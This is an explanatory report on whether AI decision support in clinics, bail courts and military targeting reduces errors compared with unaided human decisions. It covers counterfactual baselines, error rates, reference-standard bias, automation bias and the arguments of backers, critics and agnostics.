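# Does AI decision support reduce errors? Measuring it against the human decisions it replaces

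## What it means to say that AI support reduces errors

AI decision support is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Clinics use it to catch wrong diagnoses and prescriptions, courts use it to help judges decide whether to release arrested people before trial, and armed forces use it to find and choose targets. In this field, "AI" includes large language models and image recognition, but also simple formulas that turn a person's record into points. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the term for any data-driven algorithm, and the tool they tested in a Wisconsin court is a points system that a clerk could work out by hand.

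In decision support, unlike automation, a person makes the final decision. Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, writes that a military decision support system may propose a person as a target, but a human operator keeps the ultimate decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The difference can be small in practice. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, give the example of the Patriot missile system, which fires by itself in "auto-fire" mode but leaves the decision to an operator in manual mode.

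The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) similarly describes support in medicine as software that informs or influences a clinician's decision but is not intended by its makers to replace or direct the clinician's judgment. The FDA uses this description to identify software that it does not regulate as a medical device. It still regulates programs that read X-rays, but these are also decision support as long as a clinician makes the diagnosis.

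### Three settings

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, runs a tool called AI Consult inside its electronic medical records. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, a large language model reviews the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is a notice that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows a visit in which a red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic, though the clinician could have kept it.

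At a bail hearing, a judge decides on what terms to release someone whose trial may be months away. Many American courts give the judge a risk score, a number computed from the person's record that predicts an unwanted event such as a new arrest. One widely used tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). According to *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, the PSA assigns points for nine factors, including age at arrest, pending charges and missed court dates. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A judge can still release someone who scores a 5, because the final decision "always lies with the judge", according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

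The Pentagon's Project Maven gave targeting cells, the military teams that select and check targets, software that combines feeds from drones, radar and satellites and picks out objects in the images (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi recounts a US night raid in 2019 on a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

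### The same cases, decided twice

The claim that AI support reduces errors means that a human with AI makes fewer errors than they would have made alone on the same cases. Most of the difficulty in testing this claim is determining how many errors the human would have made alone.

D(0) is the decision a person would make on a case without the AI system, and D(1) is the decision the same person would make on the same case with it. To say that AI support reduces errors is to claim that, over all the cases, D(1) is wrong less often than D(0). The share of cases in which D(0) is wrong is the human baseline. But only one of the two decisions happens. For example, when a judge has the AI system's score, D(1) goes into the court record and D(0) is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same case under a different decision or a different way of deciding. When the judge has no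 score, D(1) is the counterfactual.

Barisha is unusual because the story contains a strong hint about D(0). The observers had not seen the vehicle, so without the software they would probably not have attacked it. If Barakat is right about who was inside, the software led to an error that humans alone would not have made. We cannot tell from one case whether such errors outnumber the ones the software prevented elsewhere.

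Researchers cannot rerun a hearing with a judge who has forgotten the score, so they compare groups of hearings. They randomly assign which hearings come with a score, so that the two groups are otherwise similar. The error rate in the group without scores then estimates what the error rate in the other group would have been without them. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. This design suits tools that change their users. A clinician who has read fifty alerts about missing vital signs is likely to check them on the fifty-first patient even without an alert, so that clinician's decisions without alerts would be a poor measure of how clinicians decide without AI.

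Comparing this year's errors with last year's is easier but has the same problem. Baseline drift is change over time in how well people decide without AI, and using the AI can cause it. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer initial red alerts as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors before the tool pointed them out. Unaided decisions could also get worse if people lose the habit of working without AI.

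A full evaluation also includes a comparison with AI alone, where the software's output becomes the decision. AI support can reduce errors even if the human with AI doesn't make fewer errors than AI alone. But if AI alone does better, the human is correcting some of the software's errors and introducing more than they correct.

### Counting the errors

Judging whether D(0) or D(1) is wrong requires a view of what the right decision was. When the decision is whether to act, such as whether to prescribe a drug, there are two kinds of error. A false positive is acting when there was no need to, such as prescribing an antibiotic for an infection that would have cleared by itself, jailing someone who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble, or attacking a civilian's car. A false negative is failing to act when there was a need. The misclassification rate is the share of all cases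 that are false positives or false negatives.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician working without AI sees 1,000 patients with a cough, 200 of whom need an antibiotic.

| | Clinician does not prescribe | Clinician prescribes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient does not need it | 680 (true negatives) | 120 (false positives) | 800 |
| Patient needs it | 50 (false negatives) | 150 (true positives) | 200 |
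| Total | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

The misclassification rate is (120 + 50) / 1,000, or 17%, but the same table gives other error rates. The clinician prescribes the drug to 120 of the 800 patients who do not need it, a false positive rate of 15%, and fails to prescribe it to 50 of the 200 who do, a false negative rate of 25%. Of the 270 prescriptions, 120 are needless, which is 44%. Any of these could appear in a brochure as "the error rate", so a claim that a tool halved it means little unless we know which rate is meant.

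The rows are harder to fill in than the columns. The columns record what the clinician did, while the rows need a reference standard, which is whatever the evaluators use as the correct answer, such as a biopsy, a later event, or the verdict of an expert panel. For bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues define the true state as what the arrested person would do if the judge released them without asking for money. This adds a second counterfactual to the missing decision, because when the judge does ask for money, nobody sees what the person would have done if released without that condition. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since the decision determines which outcomes they can see. The problem affects how tools are built as well as how they are tested. APPR reports that about half of the 1.5 million records gathered by the makers of the PSA were unusable because people had been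 detained or the data were incomplete.

### Accurate software, better decisions, less harm

People tend to use "reduces errors" to make three different claims. The first is about system accuracy, or how often the software's output matches the reference standard on test data. The second is about decision quality, or how often people decide correctly when they have that output. The third, which matters most to patients, defendants and civilians, is that fewer of them are harmed.

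Backers easily shift between these claims. In 2024, WTOP's *‘No room for human error’* reported that a Virginia county was about to adopt the PSA, and quoted a press release that called the system entirely automated, with "no room for human error". Taken narrowly, this means that a computer adds up points without mistakes. A judge can still jail the wrong person when the score has been added correctly. Shabibi finds that advocates of Project Maven claim both that it made targeting more accurate and that it reduced harm, and sees no evidence for either claim.

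Research on a tool often divides along the same lines. APPR sorts studies of the PSA into validation studies, which test how well the scores predict, and implementation studies, which look at how courts use the scores and what may follow for defendants. A good result in a validation study is evidence of the system's accuracy. In medicine, Korom and colleagues note that the best language models now often outperform physicians on benchmarks. In the clinics they studied, physicians who reviewed the records found fewer errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, the difference between the two groups in how many felt no better was not statistically significant. This evidence supports the claims about accuracy and decisions but leaves the claim about harm open.

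Accurate software can fail to improve decisions because live cases may differ from the test data, but it can also fail when they match perfectly. Suppose that, of the 1,000 patients, the software would get 120 wrong on its own and the clinician 170, giving accuracies of 88% and 83%. Suppose also that 60 patients are in both sets of errors. On those, the software and the clinician agree on the wrong answer, so the advice changes nothing. They disagree on 110 patients where the software is right and 60 where the clinician is right. If the clinician switches to the software's answer on *x* of the 110 and *y* of the 60, the number of errors with AI is 170 − *x* + *y*.

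| What the clinician does when they disagree | *x* (good advice taken, of 110) | *y* (bad advice taken, of 60) | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Takes some good and some bad advice | 30 | 30 | 170 |
| Takes more bad advice than good | 30 | 45 | 185 |
| Takes all advice | 110 | 60 | 120 |
| Takes only the good advice | 110 | 0 | 60 |

The software is the same in every row. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention selective ignoring as a reason why accurate recommendations may not help, and the top row is the extreme case. An ordinary clinician could produce the middle rows by holding firm when confidently wrong and giving way when right but unsure. Giving way too readily is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In this example, a clinician who accepted all the advice would still make fewer errors than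 they would unaided, because the software is better overall, but they would do no better than the software alone. If the software were weaker than the clinician, accepting everything would add errors.

Most of the possible gain from AI support depends on people telling good advice from bad. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people get better at this when they learn the correct answer after each case, because they can then compare their own accuracy with the AI's. Judges and clinicians often don't learn the correct answer. A judge who jails someone never finds out what that person would have done if released, and when a patient recovers after a needless antibiotic, the drug seems to have worked.

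Making fewer wrong decisions does not always reduce harm, either. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a wrong output from a targeting system, such as a civilian marked as a threat, does damage only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The harm therefore depends on people's decisions, but some wrong decisions do more harm than others. Suppose the tool leads the clinician to prescribe antibiotics more sparingly, so that false positives fall from 120 to 60 while false negatives rise from 50 to 60. Total errors drop from 170 to 120. If one in five missed infections puts the patient in hospital, and one in a hundred needless prescriptions causes an equally serious reaction, the expected number of seriously harmed patients rises from 11.2 to 12.6.

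In a submission to the United Nations, the International Committee of the Red Cross says that military decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if it is appropriately designed and used. But even a tool that meets this condition and lowers the share of wrong decisions can increase the number of people harmed if it also lets a targeting cell make many more decisions than before.

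## Three views on whether AI support reduces errors

Backers of AI decision support argue that people make so many mistakes on their own that even an imperfect tool will help. Critics answer that even an accurate tool can fail to improve decisions, or can lead to more harm, once busy people start using it. Others, mostly researchers who run experiments, think nobody knows yet, because hardly anyone has compared decisions made with and without the tools. Some of the people who make the best case for AI support also complain that this comparison is missing.

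### Backers: people alone make too many errors

The oldest evidence for this view comes from simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces it to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the parole board in Illinois. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for every favourable factor on a list of 21, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also used the records of 1,000 men to compare his totals with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the totals and for each psychiatrist.

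| | Predicted to keep to parole | Predicted to violate parole |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points (cut-off at ten) | 86% | 51% |

The points had only a tiny lead over the better psychiatrist in each column, but the better psychiatrist was a different person each time, and the parole board could not have known in advance which one to ask about what. The points also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say "uncertain".

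The psychologist Paul Meehl collected a dozen more comparisons like this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert using judgment or a formula predicts better when both have the same data about a person and only a few outcomes are possible. The formula counts how often each outcome followed similar data in the past. These formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. In 1986 Meehl wrote that no other controversy in social science had so many varied studies pointing "so uniformly in the same direction". Recht also reports two later reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. The formula was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions, and the results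 favoured the formula in 52% and the expert in 10%.

Recht argues that the way of scoring this contest nearly guarantees the result. Suppose everyone sees the same record *x* for each person, the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, and a prediction *p* costs the square of its distance from the outcome. If *n*ₓ of the *N* people have record *x*, and a share *q*ₓ of them reoffend, then the average cost is the sum, over all records, of

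(*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ(1 − *p*ₓ)² + (1 − *q*ₓ)*p*ₓ²]

The term in square brackets is smallest when *p*ₓ equals *q*ₓ, the rate at which people with that record reoffend. An expert who sees only the record can at best match that rate. A formula estimates the rate by counting past cases, so its estimate is close as long as new cases resemble old ones.

Inconsistency can make an expert much less accurate than a formula. Suppose 70 of 100 prisoners with identical records will keep to their parole. A formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who senses that about 30 will fail, and picks 30 on hunches unrelated to the outcome, will be right about 58 times.

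Experts can see things that are missing from the record. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician would notice the leg, but argued that somebody should count how often the clinician's exceptions turn out right, and ignore them if they do worse than the formula.

This literature is limited as evidence for decision support because it compares people alone with formulas alone. It shows that people make errors a formula would avoid, but not that they make fewer when they have the formula. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) adds that psychologists compared assessments of medical risk, while a good treatment decision also depends on what the patient prefers. Recht notes that medical risk tools can also stay the same for decades, although they stop working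 well within years.

Backers have more recent examples of erratic experts. Margulies's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* cites research in which federal judges gave very different sentences to similar defendants, and juvenile court judges ruled more harshly after the local football team lost. Radiologists who spot one abnormality on an X-ray often stop searching and miss a more serious one. Greiner, the law professor who helped run the Wisconsin bail study, has said that people should fear unguided human decisions more than AI, even though that trial did not show that the risk score made judges more accurate.

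The case for AI support in war rests on misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, draw on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of the incidents, troops had mistaken the civilians for the target, whereas commanders in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were close to a real target. An earlier report from the same research organisation, CNA (2018), describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. More precise weapons do not prevent such errors. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would warn operators when someone walks into the target area, when the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one they began following, or when a building carries a red cross.

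Margulies, a law professor, makes a similar argument from particular strikes. In Kabul in August 2021, a US drone strike killed ten people, seven of them children, after a targeting cell had watched blurry video shot from above. In Kunduz in 2015, a US aircraft took off in a hurry without its electronic list of the coordinates of protected sites and attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, killing more than 40 people. Margulies thinks that access to better technology, including AI, could prevent some deaths like these. But he also blames poor training, excessive claims of self-defence, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

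All the tools that Lewis and Ilachinski propose would give people a reason to hold fire. Software that searches for targets, like the system used at Barisha, gives them reasons to attack, so evidence about misidentification does not carry over to it. Lewis and Ilachinski say they do not see militaries seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. They also report that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20% within a year, without AI, after commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Harm per operation also fell where anyone could measure it. A military that introduced software and new rules together could easily credit the software with the effect of the rules.

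Many backers of AI decision support have a stake in whether it reduces errors. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians in the Kenyan study who had the tool made fewer errors, and that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". OpenAI supplies the model and helped fund the study, and some of its staff are co-authors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, engineers from Palantir, a software company that sells targeting tools to the Pentagon, present a program that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. CNA did both of its studies under a US government contract.

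Officers also want speed. David Deptula, a retired US general, told the magazine that he embraces such tools, and complained that planners in the campaign against Islamic State in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. If the software gives commanders confidence that no civilians are nearby, they can approve strikes sooner. Deptula doubts these tools would help in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day.

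### Critics: the gains disappear in use

In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian passenger jet and killed all 290 people on board. Margulies uses the case to illustrate confirmation bias, because officers who had decided that the plane was hostile discounted readings that showed it climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw another lesson, that an accurate tool does not prevent an error if its users reject its output. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

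People can also waste good advice by ignoring it, as clinicians in the Kenyan study did with red alerts until their managers coached them. Critics of military AI worry more about people accepting bad advice. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Viveros Álvarez (2024) describes how a system might mark someone as a target because of a remote link to a fighter, such as having gone to the same school, or come to treat all ambulances as legitimate targets because the enemy misused one. According to Viveros Álvarez, operators who are short of time tend to favour acting over not acting, so they approve the recommendation without checking it properly.

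Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems can do harm even when a person makes the decision. They study reports of how the Israeli military has used such systems since October 2023, and argue that the software's role in identifying, selecting and nominating targets can "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise warns that decision support can degrade human judgment instead of adding to it.

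Experiments support part of this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. People may therefore check software less when it has a good record on test data, which backers offer as reassurance. However, accepting every recommendation adds errors only if the software is less accurate than the person using it. Viveros Álvarez gives reasons to expect this in war, where conditions differ from the training data and enemies try to deceive the system, but gives no measured error rates for the software or its users.

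Viveros Álvarez writes that even if militaries could confirm a low margin of error, systems that propose targets at an unprecedented rate would still put thousands of civilian lives at risk. This criticism concerns the number of targets, so it does not depend on backers being wrong about the error rate. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit group, takes a position between the critics and the backers. She told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries harm fewer civilians, but that there is a tension between its speed and the need to check who is near a target.

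Most of these critics are lawyers or work for humanitarian organisations, and they want tighter rules for military AI. Viveros Álvarez, who sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI, openly advocates against relying on these systems for targeting. Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. The critics have no product to sell, but proof that decision support protects civilians would weaken their case.

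Their evidence is also second-hand, since armed forces seldom disclose how their systems work. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) notes that the Pentagon had made no official statement four and a half months after US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran. News reports can be wrong. Early coverage of Lavender, an Israeli system that generates lists of suspected fighters, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each target, which Kahn and colleagues think was probably incorrect. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine for Jewish lawyers, defends the Israeli military, arguing that it uses AI only in the intelligence-gathering phase and that legal advisers and others check each target afterwards. But the article only describes the procedure, which may not catch many errors in practice.

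### Agnostics: hardly anyone has made the comparison

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, finds both views plausible. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he accepts that AI might help soldiers tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and also that it might produce masses of wrong targets that people approve with little scrutiny. "Yet theory alone is not enough," he writes, and he calls for rigorous empirical study of how these systems affect decisions in war. His main complaint is that legal scholars mention automation bias so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it in this setting. He thinks they overlook algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, though research has found it in high-risk settings.

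Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested the assumption in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially when many civilians were likely to be hurt. The gap closed when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

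This result is a problem for critics who assume people will rubber-stamp recommendations, although people in an experiment know that nobody will die and that researchers are watching. It does not help backers much either, because the experimenters measured how willing people were to approve strikes. That shows how much they trusted each source, but not whether they approved the right strikes. If the system's recommendations were good, aversion to them would add errors. Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study.

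Kahn and colleagues came closer to comparing the same person with and without advice. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The first answer shows what each cadet would have decided alone, which real targeting cells rarely record. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task. However, committing to an answer first may make people more reluctant to take advice, and the cadets were students who had volunteered for a small course bonus. Kahn and colleagues call their findings limited.

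Some backers want the comparison too. CNA recommended in 2018 that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski divide the number of strikes that harm civilians by the total number of strikes. Both numbers are hard to get. Margulies points out that the *New York Times*, in its investigation of US air strikes, collected many doubtful cases but had no total number of strikes from which to calculate a rate. Even a complete count would include only the false positives that somebody discovered, and would leave out threats that forces failed to act on.

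The claim that nobody knows whether AI support reduces errors is weaker in medicine and the courts, where researchers have run trials. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed their method to compare the decisions of a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone, using a trial that randomizes only whether the judge sees the AI's score. Applying such results to war is risky. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* argues that machines can replace human decisions where problems are well defined and data plentiful, and that such situations are rare in military work. The gap between backers' promises and their evidence is widest in war. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* lists the promises of fewer human errors and less civilian harm, and finds them hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza.

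Agnostics have a stake in the answer too, because researchers who call for more studies often hope to run them. Their view also leaves open whether hospitals and armies should use the tools while the studies go on. That choice depends on whether people worry more about harm from unaided decisions or from the tools.

### The points in dispute

The disagreement comes down to five points:

- Backers and critics count different errors, and they compare the tool with different versions of the people it is meant to help.
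- Backers trust accuracy figures from past cases, although nobody saw what would have happened in those cases under a different decision.
- Backers expect people to take good advice and overrule bad advice, while critics expect them to ignore the good, accept the bad, or both.
- Backers judge a tool by its error rate, while critics look at the total number of errors, which can rise as the rate falls if people make many more decisions.
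- When no records show how well people decided without AI, backers rely on evidence from elsewhere, critics refuse to assume a benefit, and agnostics withhold judgment.

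## Which errors are counted, and against which human baseline

Google's software for reading mammograms caught 91% of breast cancers or 54%, depending on which cancers are counted. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on the scans of 115,973 women whom British clinics had screened in 2015 and 2016. The 91% covers only cancers that the clinics found at that screening. The 54% also covers cancers found over the next 39 months, either between screenings or at the woman's next one. Before they collect any data, researchers choose which cancers to count, which humans to compare the software with, and how much worse to consider a missed cancer than a needless recall for more tests. Any of these choices can change whether the software appears to do better or worse than the humans.

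### What counts as the correct answer

Most conditions have no test that is never wrong, as Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. For those conditions, evaluators have to check decisions against a reference standard that is itself sometimes wrong.

A biopsy is strong evidence of whether someone has a disease, but doctors take biopsies only from people already suspected of having it, so judging errors by biopsy favours whoever raised the suspicion. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's software with the pairs of trained readers who had originally read 45,602 scans from two London clinics. For every cancer found at screening, at least one of the two readers had flagged the scan, so the pairs scored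 100%. That score was almost guaranteed, because a cancer that both readers missed would not have been found at screening.

Later diagnoses reveal such misses. The same pairs had flagged only 15% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. But some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time, in which case missing them was not an error. Software can also get credit for flagging a woman who later developed cancer even if it marked the wrong spot. Kelly and colleagues found that the software flagged a quarter of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings, but located the tumour in only 58% of the women it flagged.

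Experts can judge cases that have no biopsy and no clear later event, which is why Korom and colleagues had physicians rate the records from the Kenyan clinics. But experts make mistakes too, and their mistakes distort the comparison even when they favour neither side. Suppose that a human alone is wrong in 10% of cases and a human with AI in 5%. A panel of experts decides the correct answer to a yes/no question, and is itself wrong in 10% of cases, independently of everyone else. The evaluators record an error whenever the decision and the panel disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

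- Human alone: 10% × 90% + 90% × 10% = 18%
- Human with AI: 5% × 90% + 95% × 10% = 14%

The AI halved the errors, but the measured fall is only about a fifth. In general, if the true error rate is *e* and the panel is wrong at rate *p*, the measured rate is

*m* = *e*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *e*)*p* = *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*)

The panel's mistakes multiply everyone's error rate by 1 − 2*p*, here 0.8, and then add *p*, so every difference between rates shrinks to 80% of its true size. A flawless clinician would appear to be wrong 10% of the time. Evaluators who know *p* can correct for this by solving for *e*, as long as the panel does better than guessing. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for reviewers who wrongly accept answers more often than they wrongly reject them, or the reverse. Either way, evaluators have to estimate the panel's error rate separately,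 for example by testing the panel on cases where the answer is certain.

### When the panel makes the same mistakes as the software

The formula assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent. If the panel and the decision maker are both wrong about a yes/no case, they agree, and the evaluators score the error as a correct decision. Measured errors therefore equal the decision maker's errors plus the panel's, minus twice the number they share. The table shows 1,000 cases, of which the panel gets 100 wrong.

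| | True errors | Errors shared with the panel | Measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 100 | 10 | 180 |
| Human with AI, independent panel | 50 | 5 | 140 |
| Human with AI, panel makes all the same mistakes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Human with a harmful AI, panel makes many of the same mistakes | 120 | 80 | 60 |

In the last row, the tool adds 20 errors, but the evaluators report that it removed two-thirds of the errors. The distortion can also favour unaided people. If the panel trained at the same hospital as the clinicians and shared 60 of their 100 errors, the clinicians alone would have 80 measured errors. A tool that actually halved their errors could then appear to raise them to 140.

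Expert panels can share the software's mistakes in several ways. If the experts see its output before they decide, they may follow it, which *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* calls incorporation bias. The panel may also count the software's opinion as a vote. A commentary on a study of X-rays of cats and dogs, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, objects that the study took the majority opinion as the truth and counted the AI's opinion in that majority. Developers may also have trained the software on labels from the same source that evaluators later use to score it.

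In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) show that the measured benefit of AI can depend on which labels are treated as correct. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances of sleep in overnight recordings, then revised their marks after seeing an AI's suggestions. They did significantly better with AI when judged against clinical labels that represented the AI's training standard, but no better when judged against a consensus of nine human scorers. The AI seems to have shifted their marks towards one style of scoring. The consensus included the specialists' own unaided marks, so it may have favoured the results without AI.

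*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. The researchers picked images on which the AI agreed with a public database's labels 70% of the time. By those labels, AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the labels, and judged 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, where the AI steered students towards the database's answer.

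Baltay and colleagues checked whether the AI had picked up mistakes from the database it learned from, and did not find that it had. On the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the database, the AI agreed with the database 61% of the time, compared with 82% on the rest. The panel is not clearly the better judge, since its members agreed only slightly on exact grades. The experiment shows that the result depends on the standard used, but not which standard is right.

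Sometimes the way studies set the correct answer makes little difference to the results. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a meta-analysis, found that the software caught 92% of fractures in studies where at least two experts set the correct answer and 90% in studies that set it another way. Experts may disagree less about fractures than about early arthritis. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, recommends scoring the same decisions against other plausible labels to see whether the conclusion holds.

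### Which humans, with which tools

Evidence that AI matches a radiologist comes mainly from studies with one reader per scan or an unusually high proportion of cancers, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*. In many European screening programmes, two people read every scan. In Britain, further readers arbitrate if the two disagree, and some clinics arbitrate every recall.

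Warren and colleagues tested the software inside this process, as a replacement for the second reader. Before arbitration, the human and the software together flagged 65.4% of cancers over the long follow-up, against 55.7% for two humans, though they also raised more false alarms. After 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases as they would in their clinics, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arbitrators had rejected many of the software's correct alarms along with the false ones. Clinics would still save work, because the software cut initial human readings by 46%, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

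A live trial can also compare AI support with usual practice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard double reading or to a process in which software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. They also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's goal of showing that AI support was no worse.

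Some studies weaken the human baseline by withholding information that clinicians normally have. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed two experiments that cover six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician judging one case. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinicians sometimes saw the patient's history and sometimes did not. Clinicians and AI estimated the probability *p* that the patient had the disease, and each estimate scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the disease was present and 0 if not. An estimate of 70% scored 0.91 if the disease was present. The table shows how much higher or lower clinicians with AI scored, on average, than each alternative.

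| Setting | Reads | Compared with clinician alone | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
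| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

Clinicians with AI beat clinicians alone in all six settings and AI alone in none, so a study could count six successes or six failures depending on which baseline it used. In both X-ray designs, the gain over clinicians alone was smaller when they had the patient's history, and too small to rule out chance. The difference between the gains with and without the history could also be due to chance. The scores measure how good the probabilities were, so a better score does not necessarily mean fewer wrong yes/no decisions. The clinicians were also taking part in experiments, and some saw the same case more than once. Khosravi and Huo propose a way to measure the missing baselines once a tool is in use.

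*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Where humans were better than AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where AI was better, the combination did worse than AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

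Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same study design was used for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. In identifying birds, AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

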